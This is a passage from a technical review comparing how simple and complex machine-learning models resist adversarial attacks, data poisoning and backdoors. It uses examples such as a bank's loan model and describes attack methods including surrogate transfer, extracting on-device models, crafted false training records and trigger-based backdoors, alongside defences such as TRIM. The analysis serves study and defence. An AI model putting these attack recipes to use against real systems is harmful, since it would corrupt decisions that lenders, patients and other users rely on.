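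Logistic regression can collapse in the same way, and we can calculate when. Assume the two classes are equally common and the attacker can change every feature by up to ε. In adversarial training, each unit of weight on a feature lets the attacker lower the correct class's score by ε. It raises that score by an average of at most half the difference between the two classes' averages on that feature. If ε is at least as large as this increase for every feature, the best weights are all zero, and because the problem is convex, no other weights do better. In Nakkiran's first task, the class averages are +0.02 and −0.02, so an ε of 0.02 is enough to make all 10,000 weights zero.

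For networks, the collapse may partly be a failure of training. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) used a modified form of adversarial training on MNIST networks, the smallest of which had half as many filters and hidden units as Mądry's smallest. Only that smallest network collapsed, and only in one setting. However, avoiding collapse doesn't make a small network as robust as a large one.

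Mądry and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, to compare a network with a version ten times wider, which has roughly a hundred times as many weights.

| Training | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Ten times wider | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Against PGD | Original | 79.4% | 43.7% |
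| Against PGD | Ten times wider | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack by more than 40 percentage points, while widening the network added only two or three. Widening did more to limit the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training, which was 8 points in the wider network and 13 in the original.

Mądry and colleagues also concluded that "capacity alone helps", because larger networks resisted simple one-step attacks better even after ordinary training. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* disputes this, finding that larger networks have smaller gradients, which weakens attacks that follow the gradient, but they were no more robust against a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) likewise found steady gains from size only with adversarial training. Without it, robustness peaked at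 an intermediate size.

### When the shortage is of data

The wider CIFAR-10 network had enough capacity to fit its attacked training images, with an average loss of 0.02 on them, compared with 1.11 for the original network. Yet it misclassified more than half of new images under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that such networks may have too few training examples.

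"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" studies two classes whose examples scatter around opposite centres in d dimensions. With the right amount of scatter, a linear classifier can reach 99% accuracy after seeing a single labelled example, by using that example as its weights (with the signs reversed if it came from the negative class). To be just as accurate under an attack that moves every feature by ε, it needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d.

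For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, each coordinate of the centre is +1 or −1, and the scatter has a standard deviation of 5. Each weight learned from one example is the correct value, +1 or −1, plus an error of about 5. On a new input the errors mostly cancel, so the score averages 10,000 in the right direction with a standard deviation of about 2,600, and nearly every decision is correct. The errors no longer cancel when an attacker chooses which way to move each feature. The absolute weights add up to about 41,000, so moving every feature by 0.25 shifts the score by about 10,000, and the classifier does no better than guessing. Averaging 100 examples makes the errors ten times smaller and reduces the sum of the absolute weights to about 10,000. The same attack then shifts the score by only 2,500, and almost every decision stays correct.

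Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better than a linear classifier here, whatever kind of model it produces, so a larger model would not make up for the missing examples.

The result changes when every feature is either +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's first task, and the learner has to discover which way each feature points. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate, but one that rounds its inputs needs no more. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and when Schmidt and colleagues added only a rounding layer to an MNIST network, the network came close to the best published robustness against changes of 0.1. They regard MNIST as a particularly easy case, so its results are a poor guide to how much capacity other tasks need.

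### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's argument for large models covers many more kinds of model and data. It concerns the Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of inputs x and x′. It measures how steep the model f is at its steepest. For a linear model it is simply ‖w‖₂, the ℓ2 norm of the weights. If L is small, small changes to an input can have only small effects.

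According to the law of robustness, a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(nd/p). This bound omits logarithmic factors and a multiplier that shrinks as the fit approaches the noise level. About n parameters are normally enough to fit n examples, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d. Reducing it to order 1 takes about nd parameters.

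Bubeck and Sellke sketch the proof for random labels of +1 and −1. In many dimensions, the outputs of a smooth function cluster tightly around their average, so a smooth function rarely matches random labels. The chance that one particular function with Lipschitz constant L matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

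The law holds under several conditions:

- The labels contain noise that the inputs can't explain, and the model's average squared error on the training data is below the level of that noise.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and the output changes smoothly as they change.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the clustering property used in the proof, or come from a mixture of distributions that each satisfy it. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have the property.

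The bound is close to the best possible under these conditions, because a model that stores every training example and puts a smooth bump around each one needs n(d + 1) parameters and has a Lipschitz constant of order 1.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. Mądry's networks reached 95% accuracy under attack with about 3 million parameters, far fewer than the law seems to require. Bubeck and Sellke reply that handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. An effective dimension of 15 to 150 would reduce nd to about 1 to 10 million. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the law concerns training error and steepness in the ℓ2 norm, while Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks. They used the same reasoning to suggest that robust models for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs,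 might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained robustly on it at the time had at most about a billion.

The law puts no meaningful lower limit on the steepness of an ordinary linear regression with far more data than features, because such a model hardly fits the noise. If the bank fits 11 parameters to a million loans and the true relationship is linear, the expected training error is only 11 parts in a million below the noise level. If the relationship isn't linear, the error is higher. The limit would matter if the bank had more features than loans and fitted every loan exactly. A linear model has about as many parameters as features, so √(nd/p) would then be about √n, and adding features wouldn't reduce it.

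Bubeck and Sellke note that larger models can avoid the law's conclusion too, if the developer stops training once the error reaches the noise level. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, doesn't avoid that conclusion, because the small network still has to satisfy almost the same bound.

The factor of d depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proved a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution of inputs, so a number of parameters proportional to n could be enough. For MNIST, that would be roughly 60,000 parameters instead of 47 million. Both results set only a minimum steepness, so a model with enough parameters can still be very steep. *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022) repeated some of Mądry's experiments and found support for the law, but argued that size may not be enough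 for full robustness.

### When extra parameters hurt

The law describes what it takes to fit noise smoothly, but fitting noise may not be worthwhile. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, studied a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training sets only the N weights of the output layer. This let them vary the number of trained parameters without changing the number of inputs, which is impossible in an ordinary linear model. The target was a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the attacker could change each example's inputs by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. They derived an exact formula for the error under attack as the numbers of parameters, examples and inputs grow in proportion.

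With almost no attack, the error was lowest when N was infinitely large. With ε = 0.1 and at least 100 examples per input dimension, adding parameters increased the error under attack over the whole range in one setting. For some weaker attacks, the best network still had more parameters than examples, but adding parameters beyond some size increased the error. For ε of 1 or more, the adversarially trained network did worse at every size than a model that always predicts zero. An attack with ε = 1 is severe because it can shift the output of even the true linear function by a full standard deviation.

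These findings are compatible with the law, because a smaller model that doesn't fit the noise can have a small Lipschitz constant. They are also compatible with Nakkiran's examples, because the tasks differ. Hassani and Javanmard's target is linear, so extra nonlinear features aren't needed to fit it and give the network more ways to fit noise. Nakkiran chose tasks that linear classifiers can't do robustly.

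*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines the link between the law and performance on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke had left open. One of its lemmas shows that a model that fits noise smoothly can have a small error under attack on its training data and still have a large error on new data. If a model fits its training data exactly, an attacker who moves an input by ρ can cause a squared error of at most (Lρ)² on those data. On new data, no model's average squared error can be below the noise level, even without an attack. With L = 1, ρ = 0.1 and a noise level of 0.25, the error under attack is at most 0.01 on the training data and at least 0.25 on new data. The paper's main lower bound on steepness grows as n^(1/d) and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For MNIST's 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the bound hardly restricts how smooth a model can be.

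Two models of the same size can also differ greatly in how large a change they withstand. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, considered d random training examples in d dimensions, each with its own class. They proved that a network without any "max" steps that outputs exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for the others can be fooled by a change whose size stays bounded, however large d is and however many hidden units the network has. A classifier that picks the nearest training example withstands any change smaller than about √(d/2), which is about 71 when d is 10,000. Comparing distances to stored examples amounts to comparing one weighted sum per class, so this classifier is also linear. Written as weighted sums, the two models have the same number of weights. The network is fragile because fitting the outputs exactly makes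 it rely on only a small part of each example.

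## What experiments find when simple and complex classifiers are attacked

The proofs allow either simple or complex models to be harder to fool, and experiments have found both results. On images, a small neural network withstood attacks better than linear classifiers. On network traffic, logistic regression withstood several attacks that fooled neural networks nearly every time, and networks with one hidden layer did better than networks with five.

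### Linear classifiers and neural networks under the same attacks

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* compared a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small convolutional network, which slides pattern detectors across a picture. The images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. The researchers used the fast gradient sign method, a randomised version of it, PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. They counted only images that a model had classified correctly before the attack. Under every attack, more of the network's classifications stayed correct than those of either linear model.

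The comparison is still unfair even when it leaves out the images that a model already got wrong. The linear models were less accurate, especially on the two photo datasets, and the researchers acknowledge that this affects the result. A model that is often wrong probably classifies many of the remaining images correctly by only a small margin, so a small change is enough to make it misclassify them. The experiment mostly shows that a linear model is easy to fool on a task it does badly. The MNIST result is stronger evidence, because linear classifiers can read most handwritten digits.

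Classifiers of similar accuracy gave a different ranking. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) trained nine kinds of classifier to detect intrusions in a standard set of network traffic with 80 features, then ran twelve attacks on them. Before the attacks, all nine caught between 97% and 99% of malicious traffic. Half of the attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the model's error fastest. The other half only send queries and use the model's outputs.

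Four of the gradient attacks, including PGD, fooled logistic regression 6.2% of the time and the four neural networks between 92% and 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call logistic regression the most robust model they tested. But all four attacks could change each feature by at most 0.05. Other attacks could change the features by a total of 1, so they could concentrate the change on a few features. The table shows the success rate of the best attack under each limit.

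| Classifier | Every feature moves by up to 0.05 (ℓ∞) | Features move by a total of 1 (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.2% | 98.4% |
| Support vector machine | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Decision tree | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 37.7% | 97.9% |
| XGBoost (trees that correct one another) | 79.8% | 97.7% |
| Ordinary neural network | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 96.7% |

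Logistic regression loses its advantage in the right-hand column, probably because the model relied heavily on a few features, which was also the weakness of the original Android malware detector. In a linear model, moving every feature by 0.05 shifts the score by a twentieth of the summed absolute weights, while moving one feature by 1 shifts it by that feature's whole weight. The second shift must have been much larger, so the largest weight was probably well over a twentieth of the total.

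An intruder who pads packets or slows down a connection changes a few traffic features a lot. Small, independent changes to all 80 features would be harder to make, because many of them depend on one another. The attacks in the right-hand column are therefore arguably more realistic, and every type of classifier is vulnerable to them.

Gradient attacks don't work on the tree models because a tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. But HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's final decisions, fooled all three kinds of tree model at least 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the ordinary neural network and 40% for logistic regression. Adding complexity by combining classifiers didn't help much, since HopSkipJump also fooled a mixture of trees and networks 97% of the time.

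### Shallow networks for intrusion detection

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026, draft) reports a much larger experiment on network traffic, which tested about 2,200 neural network configurations. The networks had one to five hidden layers and took 12 to 123 features. They also used different activation functions, the functions that hidden units apply to their weighted sums. The experiment compared ReLU, the "max" step in the bank's network, with two smoother functions.

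The attacker in these tests knew every parameter and used one of three gradient attacks. On average, each attack succeeded more often against deeper networks at every perturbation budget. Attacks also generally succeeded more often against networks with more features, as the √d rule would predict for an attacker who can change every feature.

The smallest feature set was an exception. With budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, networks with 12 features were easier to fool than networks with 30. elShehaby and Matrawy kept the 12 features that best separated the classes, and they suggest that any change to so few important features is likely to matter. The 12-feature networks were also worse at detecting intrusions. Their F1 scores, which combine missed intrusions and false alarms, were between 0.96 and 0.98, while every 30-feature network scored at least 0.995.

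The researchers' recommended design has one hidden layer, ReLU and about 30 features. With an attack budget of 0.5 (half a standard deviation of each numerical feature), attacks fooled this undefended network less than 30% of the time, but fooled adversarially trained networks with four and five layers more than half the time. The networks also differed in their features, since the deeper ones used all 123, so the comparison can't show that adversarial training is a poor substitute for a simple design. Testing that would have required training the recommended network adversarially as well.

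They also measured how far the attacks lowered the model's confidence in the correct class. Confidence often fell sharply in the one-layer networks even when the decision stayed the same, but hardly fell at all in the five-layer ones. They conclude that deep networks are confidently wrong under attack. This is hard to accept, because an attack can't flip a correct decision without lowering the correct class's probability relative to another class. The tiny median drop suggests instead that many attacks on the deepest networks had almost no effect, while the rest succeeded.

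The larger concern is that all three attacks follow gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. A unit that is switched off passes back a gradient of zero, so the attack gets no information about what would happen if a larger change switched it on. If they are right, these attacks may have missed inputs that fool the recommended network. They also consider gradient attacks impractical against real intrusion detectors, which outsiders usually can't query, and expect intruders to make simple, blind changes instead.

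### Larger and deeper image networks

Depth had the opposite effect in an experiment on photographs. In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) attacked networks of several depths from each of three families. The attacks used only the models' answers and were tested on images that all the selected models classified correctly. On ImageNet, fooling the deeper networks in a family generally took a more visible change. In one example, a picture of an airship had to lose 8.4% of its structural similarity to the original before HopSkipJump fooled an 18-layer network, compared with 16.3% for a 50-layer network and 28.6% for a 152-layer one.

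The two studies may disagree about depth because they used different data. On ImageNet, the 152-layer network was more accurate than the 18-layer one, so the extra layers were useful. On network traffic, one hidden layer was already almost perfect, so the other four could add little accuracy but could still add weaknesses. CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, fits this explanation, because the deepest network there was slightly less accurate than the shallowest and depth didn't consistently improve robustness. CIFAR-10 fits less well, because depth improved robustness there while hardly changing accuracy.

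When Juraev and colleagues compared networks from different families, parameter count turned out to be a poor guide.

| Network | Parameters | Average change needed by HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 144 million | 2.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 5.5% |
| Inception V3 | 27 million | 5.8% |
| Xception | 23 million | 8.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 million | 8.1% |
| MobileNet V2 | 3.5 million | 2.8% |
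| ShuffleNet V2 | 2.3 million | 1.5% |

The largest network was about as easy to fool as one with a fortieth of its parameters. The medium-sized networks did best, which Juraev and colleagues attribute to the networks' designs. The order changed on the smaller CIFAR images, where fooling the lightest networks took larger changes than fooling the others under two of the three attacks. HopSkipJump was limited to 20 rounds, so its figures reflect how hard it was to find a working change as well as how small that change could be.

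Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a much clearer benefit from size. They tested 36 image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and fitted the average attack success rate, in percent, as

141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(number of parameters)

The formula gives a success rate of about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. Larger models usually have more training data too, but a tenfold increase in parameters alone lowered the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, compared with half a point for a tenfold increase in data alone.

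The researchers randomly changed the colours or brightness of images, laid geometric patterns over them, altered the objects in them, and used natural corruptions and artistic renderings. They didn't search for a model's weak points, so the results measure how well a model handles unusual images. The results are relevant when someone lays a pattern over a banned image to get it past a content filter, but they reveal little about how a model would fare against an attacker who optimises each change. Random changes mostly cancel out in a linear model while chosen ones add up, so a model can do well on one test and fail the other. Zimmerli and colleagues call for the same analysis with gradient attacks.

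The formula also doesn't work for very small models. For the bank's 11-parameter regression, it gives an impossible success rate of 127%. Even within the range it covers, training can matter more than size. An ordinary ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, was among the easiest models to fool. After further training in which half the images carried a geometric pattern, it came close to human performance on patterns of that kind, although the improvement didn't carry over to new colour schemes.

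Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier research in which size mattered less against optimised attacks. Larger ImageNet networks were generally more robust under AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks used by default in the public ranking RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose with the size of the model and the dataset but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

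### When gradient attacks fail for the wrong reason

Gradient masking can make even a logistic regression look safe. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant who will default a score of z = 20. The predicted probability of default is then about two billionths short of 1, and a computer that uses standard 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the error with respect to the inputs is

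(p − y)w

where y is the true answer, here 1. Since p is also 1, the gradient is zero for every fact on the form. The fast gradient sign method changes nothing, and the test records a failed attack.

An attacker who uses the score z instead of the probability avoids this problem. The signs of the weights still give the best change, and if the weights are large enough that a change within the budget can lower the score by 20, the application is approved. The owner of a linear model can avoid the problem altogether by calculating the smallest change that flips each decision, but the owner of a neural network usually has to run several different attacks and count an input as safe only if all of them fail.

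Testing a classifier with only one attack can be misleading, as the results for CARE's support vector machine show. Carlini and Wagner's attack, normally one of the strongest, fooled it 1.6% of the time, while the one-step fast gradient sign method fooled it 97.9% of the time under the same limit. A tester who ran only Carlini and Wagner's attack would have rated the support vector machine as more robust than logistic regression.

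Confident predictions may also have exaggerated one result in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*. The paper found that as artificial images were added to the training set, robustness first fell and then climbed towards 100%, while the gradients shrank because the network had become very confident. It argues that this robustness is genuine because the experiment added no defence that could hide the gradients. But confidence alone can hide them, as in the bank example. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which doesn't rely on the gradient of the usual error, started to fall only with a larger training set. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the gradient attacks are likely to overstate it.

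The same network can become easier or harder to fool as its training data grow, so a ranking of two models trained on 10,000 examples may not hold when they are trained on a million.

### Fewer classes, same network

Some researchers use "simple" to describe the task rather than the model. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained the same kind of network to pick out one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They varied the number of labels used in training, from two (such as "dog" and "other") to a separate label for every class. They then tested all the networks on whether an image belonged to the chosen class.

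Networks trained with more labels were easier to fool. Cutting the number from ten to six made little difference, but cutting it to four or two made the network clearly more robust. With ordinary training and no attacks, extra labels slightly improved accuracy. The network's size hardly changed between versions, because only its final layer depends on the number of labels. Task difficulty can therefore affect robustness with almost no change in parameter count, so it is risky to compare a detector that separates two kinds of traffic with a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes.

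Qian and colleagues then built a ten-class classifier from ten two-class networks, choosing the class whose network gave the highest score. To rule out gradient masking, they included an attack that replaced the final choice with a smooth approximation, which kept the gradients usable. Under a 20-step ℓ2 PGD attack, the combined classifier got 63.5% of images right, compared with 61.5% for a single network of the same design. Combining networks of a smaller design raised accuracy from 47.4% to 55.4%. These gains came from simpler parts, but the combined classifier had about ten times as many parameters as the single network.

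### Attacks that transfer between models

An attacker who can't query a model or see its parameters can train a substitute, called a surrogate, on similar data, develop an attack on it, and hope that the attack transfers to the target. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) studied what makes attacks transfer between linear classifiers, random forests and neural networks, using data on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware.

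Suppose the attacker can change an input by a distance of ε in the ℓ2 norm and moves it along the surrogate's gradient. For small changes, the target's error rises by about

ε‖g‖ cos θ

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A perfect surrogate has an angle of zero and gives the attacker the full ε‖g‖. If the gradients are at right angles, the attack has no effect at this level of approximation.

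The size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖, limits how much an attacker can achieve, whichever surrogate they use. Demontis and colleagues found that targets with larger gradients were more vulnerable and that stronger regularisation can reduce the gradients. They treat a model's complexity as depending partly on settings such as regularisation strength, so two linear classifiers with the same number of weights can differ in complexity, and in how well they resist attack, if one is more strongly regularised. For a linear model, though, regularisation helps only if it shrinks the weights more than the scores.

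A simple target's gradient is easier to approximate with a surrogate. The bank's logistic regression has 11 parameters and a single best solution, so anyone who trains the same kind of model on enough similar loans will get nearly the same weights. The angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is then small, and keeping the parameters secret gives little protection. Neural networks trained on different data can vary more, although attacks often transfer between them too.

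Simple models can also make better surrogates. A complex model's error tends to rise and fall irregularly as the input changes, so an attack can get stuck at a point that fools only that model. A simpler model has a smoother error surface, which makes it easier to find a change that also works on other models. Someone who wanted to fool the bank's neural network might therefore do better by practising on a logistic regression than on a neural network of their own. Attackers can also use a surrogate that has gradients to develop attacks on decision trees, which have none.

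Attacks transfer better from a surrogate to the target model when they push an input well past the surrogate's decision boundary instead of stopping as soon as the decision changes, so Demontis and colleagues used these high-confidence attacks. Juraev and colleagues found that attacks that stop at the boundary are easy to undo. In their experiment, HopSkipJump made a 152-layer network classify an airship as a sea cucumber with 63% confidence. Saving the altered picture as a compressed JPEG restored the correct label with nearly complete confidence.

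### Pruned, quantised and distilled networks

Developers often shrink a finished network so that it can run on a phone. They can use pruning, distillation or quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits and so makes the file smaller without changing the number of parameters. Pruning removes parameters while the inputs and the task stay the same, so it is a direct test of the common advice that smaller models are easier to secure.

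*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) found that pruned image networks were about as robust as the networks they came from. In one test, pruned and unpruned versions of networks from other families did equally well against adversarial examples made with a ResNet-50. This is evidence that pruning neither helps nor hurts much against transferred attacks, but it's weaker evidence about an attacker who has the pruned network and can design an attack for it.

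*Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) studied universal attacks, in which a single pattern fools a model on many different inputs. Compression didn't make networks immune, although some methods gave more protection than others. The patterns transferred less well between versions of a network compressed in different ways. The researchers suggest that a company could put differently compressed versions on different devices, so that one pattern wouldn't work on all of them. An attacker could still develop patterns that work, but would need several.

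Publishing a compressed version of a model can also put the original at risk. A company might keep a large model on its own servers, where attackers can only send queries, and release a small version for phones. Anyone with such a phone can extract the small model's parameters, develop a white-box attack on it and use the result as a starting point for attacking the large one. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) tested this on 19 networks and found that the small versions made the large ones easier to attack.

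The formula for transfer shows why a pruned copy can be a good surrogate. Suppose a developer prunes a linear model by setting its smallest weights to zero, and those weights account for 10% of the squared length of the weight vector. The cosine of the angle between the old and new weights is √0.9, or about 0.95. An attacker who has only the pruned copy and is limited in the ℓ2 norm can therefore shift the original's score by about 95% of the maximum possible. This can be true even if the developer removed half the parameters or more, since small weights can be numerous. A distilled network has new parameters and perhaps a new architecture, so its gradients may line up less closely with the original's, but it is still trained to give the same answers.

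The study of universal attacks suggests that a company may make it harder to fool every phone with one pattern by releasing several differently compressed versions of its model. But this also gives attackers several models similar to the one on the company's servers, and they can look for a change to an input that fools all of these versions before sending the servers any queries.

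## Corrupted training data and hidden backdoors

Someone who can slip false records into the bank's loan history affects the model itself and therefore every later decision, whereas an applicant who misstates an answer on the form affects only one. Linear regression offers little natural protection against false records. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear regression, chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so the fitted line bends towards a record that is far from all the others.

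### How far one record can move a line

Take three records with a single feature: (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The least-squares line passes through all three and has a slope of 1. An attacker now adds the record (10, −10). The average x becomes 2.5 and the average y becomes −2.5, so the slope is

Σ(xᵢ − 2.5)(yᵢ + 2.5) / Σ(xᵢ − 2.5)² = −73/77 ≈ −0.95

One false record has reversed the relationship. If the attacker adds (10, t) instead, the slope is (2 + 7.5t)/77, so the attacker can give it any value by choosing t. With t = −1,000, the slope is about −97.

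Statisticians measure a record's pull on the fit by its leverage. With one feature, the leverage of record i is

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where n is the number of records and x̄ is the average x. If the record's y rises by 1, the line's prediction for that record rises by hᵢ. The false record has a leverage of 0.98, so the line follows it almost exactly wherever the attacker puts it.

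Model size does matter here, on average. The leverages in a least-squares fit add up to the number of parameters, as long as no feature is redundant. With 11 parameters and a million loans, the bank's average leverage is 11 in a million, but with only twenty loans it is 0.55. In a linear model with as many parameters as records, every leverage is 1 and the model reproduces each record exactly, including the false ones. But an attacker can far exceed the average, because a record with an extremely large income can have a leverage close to 1 even among a million loans.

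The breakdown point is a worst-case measure of the smallest share of records an attacker must control to push an estimate arbitrarily far. For the median of a list of numbers, it is about half. For ordinary least squares, controlling one record is enough, whether the model has two parameters or two hundred.

The false record is also hard to spot afterwards. It lies only 0.39 from the new line, while the genuine records at −1 and 1 lie 1.8 and 2.1 from it. An analyst who deleted the worst-fitting record would delete a genuine one. For least squares, dividing each record's error by 1 − hᵢ gives the exact error that record would have if the line were fitted without it, with no retraining. For the false record this is −20, which makes it easy to spot. However, the attacker can defeat this test by adding the record twice. Leaving out one copy then changes the line little because the other copy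 remains, so each copy's error on this test is only −0.39.

### False records that look normal

A bank could block the example above by rejecting any record with an impossible value. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) therefore studies attackers who keep every value within the normal range. The paper tests attacks on ordinary least squares and three regularised versions of it: ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights; LASSO, which penalises their absolute values; and elastic net, which penalises both.

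Their strongest attack starts with copies of genuine records and typically replaces each outcome with the opposite extreme. It then repeatedly retrains the model and makes the small change to each false record that would increase the error most. The simplicity of linear regression helps the attacker here, because the training problem is convex and an exact formula gives the effect of moving a false record on the final weights. An attacker of a neural network has to approximate that effect. A cruder attack needs much less information. It draws random records with roughly the same averages and correlations as the real data, pushes each feature to the end of its range and sets the outcome to whichever extreme does more damage. This attack takes a fraction of a second and is usually only somewhat less effective.

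Jagielski and colleagues tried these attacks on models that predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each dataset, and false records made up between 4% and 20% of the training data. In the worst case, the mean squared error rose to 155.7 times its original value. With 20% false records, the median change in LASSO's predicted warfarin dose was 139%. Even with 8%, the predicted dose changed by about 75% or more for half of the patients.

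The attacks damaged the loan model much less. With outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, the best optimised attack on LASSO raised the mean squared error to 0.038 for loans and 0.369 for houses, or typical errors of about 0.19 and 0.61. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the loans did not follow a straight-line relationship, so the original errors were already large and there was less accuracy to lose. The house data also had 275 features after processing, compared with 89 for the loans, which probably gave each record more leverage.

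### Trimming the worst records

Methods from robust statistics mostly failed against these attacks because they target outliers, and the false records resembled genuine ones. In one test on house prices, poisoning multiplied the error of ridge regression by 60. The error was another 3.3 times higher with Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight. RANSAC, which fits many random subsets and discards records that don't agree with them, reduced the damage but left the error at 4.7 times its original level.

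Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM for training data that contains n genuine records and p false ones. TRIM fits a model to n records picked at random, finds the n records that this model predicts best, refits the model to those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. In their tests on ridge and LASSO regression, TRIM took about 0.02 seconds and brought the error to at most 1% above that of the unpoisoned model.

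They also proved a bound, and the reasoning is short. Consider the best possible choice of n records and weights, meaning the one with the smallest total squared error. That total can't exceed the error of the clean model on the n genuine records, because those records were available to choose. At least n − p of the chosen records are genuine, so the average squared error on these is at most

n / (n − p) × the clean model's mean squared error

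With 20 false records for every 100 genuine ones, the factor is 1.25. The proof holds regardless of how the attacker designed the false records. Earlier guarantees for robust regression required stronger assumptions. One method assumed that the features were uncorrelated and had few extreme values. When Jagielski and colleagues ran it on real data that did not meet these assumptions, its error reached 63,087 times that of an undefended model.

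TRIM's bound applies only to the best possible choice, which TRIM may not find. In the four-record example, TRIM recovers the slope of 1 only if its random starting set leaves out the false record. From each of the other three starting sets, it settles on a slope of about −0.9 or −1.1 and discards a genuine record. That example is harsher than the published tests, since a quarter of the data is false and the false record lies far outside the normal range. But the published attacks targeted ordinary training, and someone who knew that the bank used TRIM could design false records that it would fail to remove.

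The owner also has to tell TRIM how many records are false. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that the defence depends heavily on this number. If the estimate is too low, some false records remain, and if it is too high, TRIM removes genuine records that may contain useful information. Either mistake increases the error on new data. Even with the right number, the bound does not cover genuine records that TRIM leaves out. If the bank has a few unusual borrowers, such as farmers with seasonal incomes, the trimmed model could misjudge all of them and still satisfy the bound.

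The proof does not require a linear model, but it limits only the error on training records, and the bank cares about the error on new applicants. For a regression with 11 parameters and thousands of loans, the two errors are normally close, so the bound is useful. A large neural network may fit every training record exactly, including the false ones. Its low training error is then weak evidence that it will predict well for new applicants, and TRIM has no large errors to find. This is a better reason to think linear models are easier to defend against poisoning, and it depends on the model's capacity relative to the amount of data.

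### Room for a backdoor

A model with a backdoor has to learn the backdoor as well as its normal task, so it needs spare capacity. Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out how much in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*.

In Manoj and Blum's setting, the attacker takes examples from one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true class, labels them as the other class and mixes them into the training data. Training then picks any model that makes no errors on the combined data. Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a class of models can label in any way while still classifying normal data correctly. They proved that a backdoor attack can succeed if the capacity is at least 1 for the inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, but not if it is 0. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

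Suppose the bank's form has an eleventh field for a promotional code, and every past applicant left it at 0, so the weight on this field has no effect on past decisions. The attacker inserts records of typical defaulters with the code set to 1 and marks them as having repaid. To fit both these records and the genuine ones, training has to give the code a large negative weight. The bank will then approve later defaulters who enter the code, so even this 12-parameter model has a backdoor.

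In general, if the data vary in only s of d possible directions, a linear classifier has a memorisation capacity of at least d − s. An attacker may not need to know which directions are unused, because Manoj and Blum proved that a randomly chosen direction will usually work as a trigger if d is large enough compared with s and the two classes are far enough apart. A spam filter with a 50,000-word vocabulary is a plausible target, since the attacker could use a trigger word that almost never appears in genuine messages.

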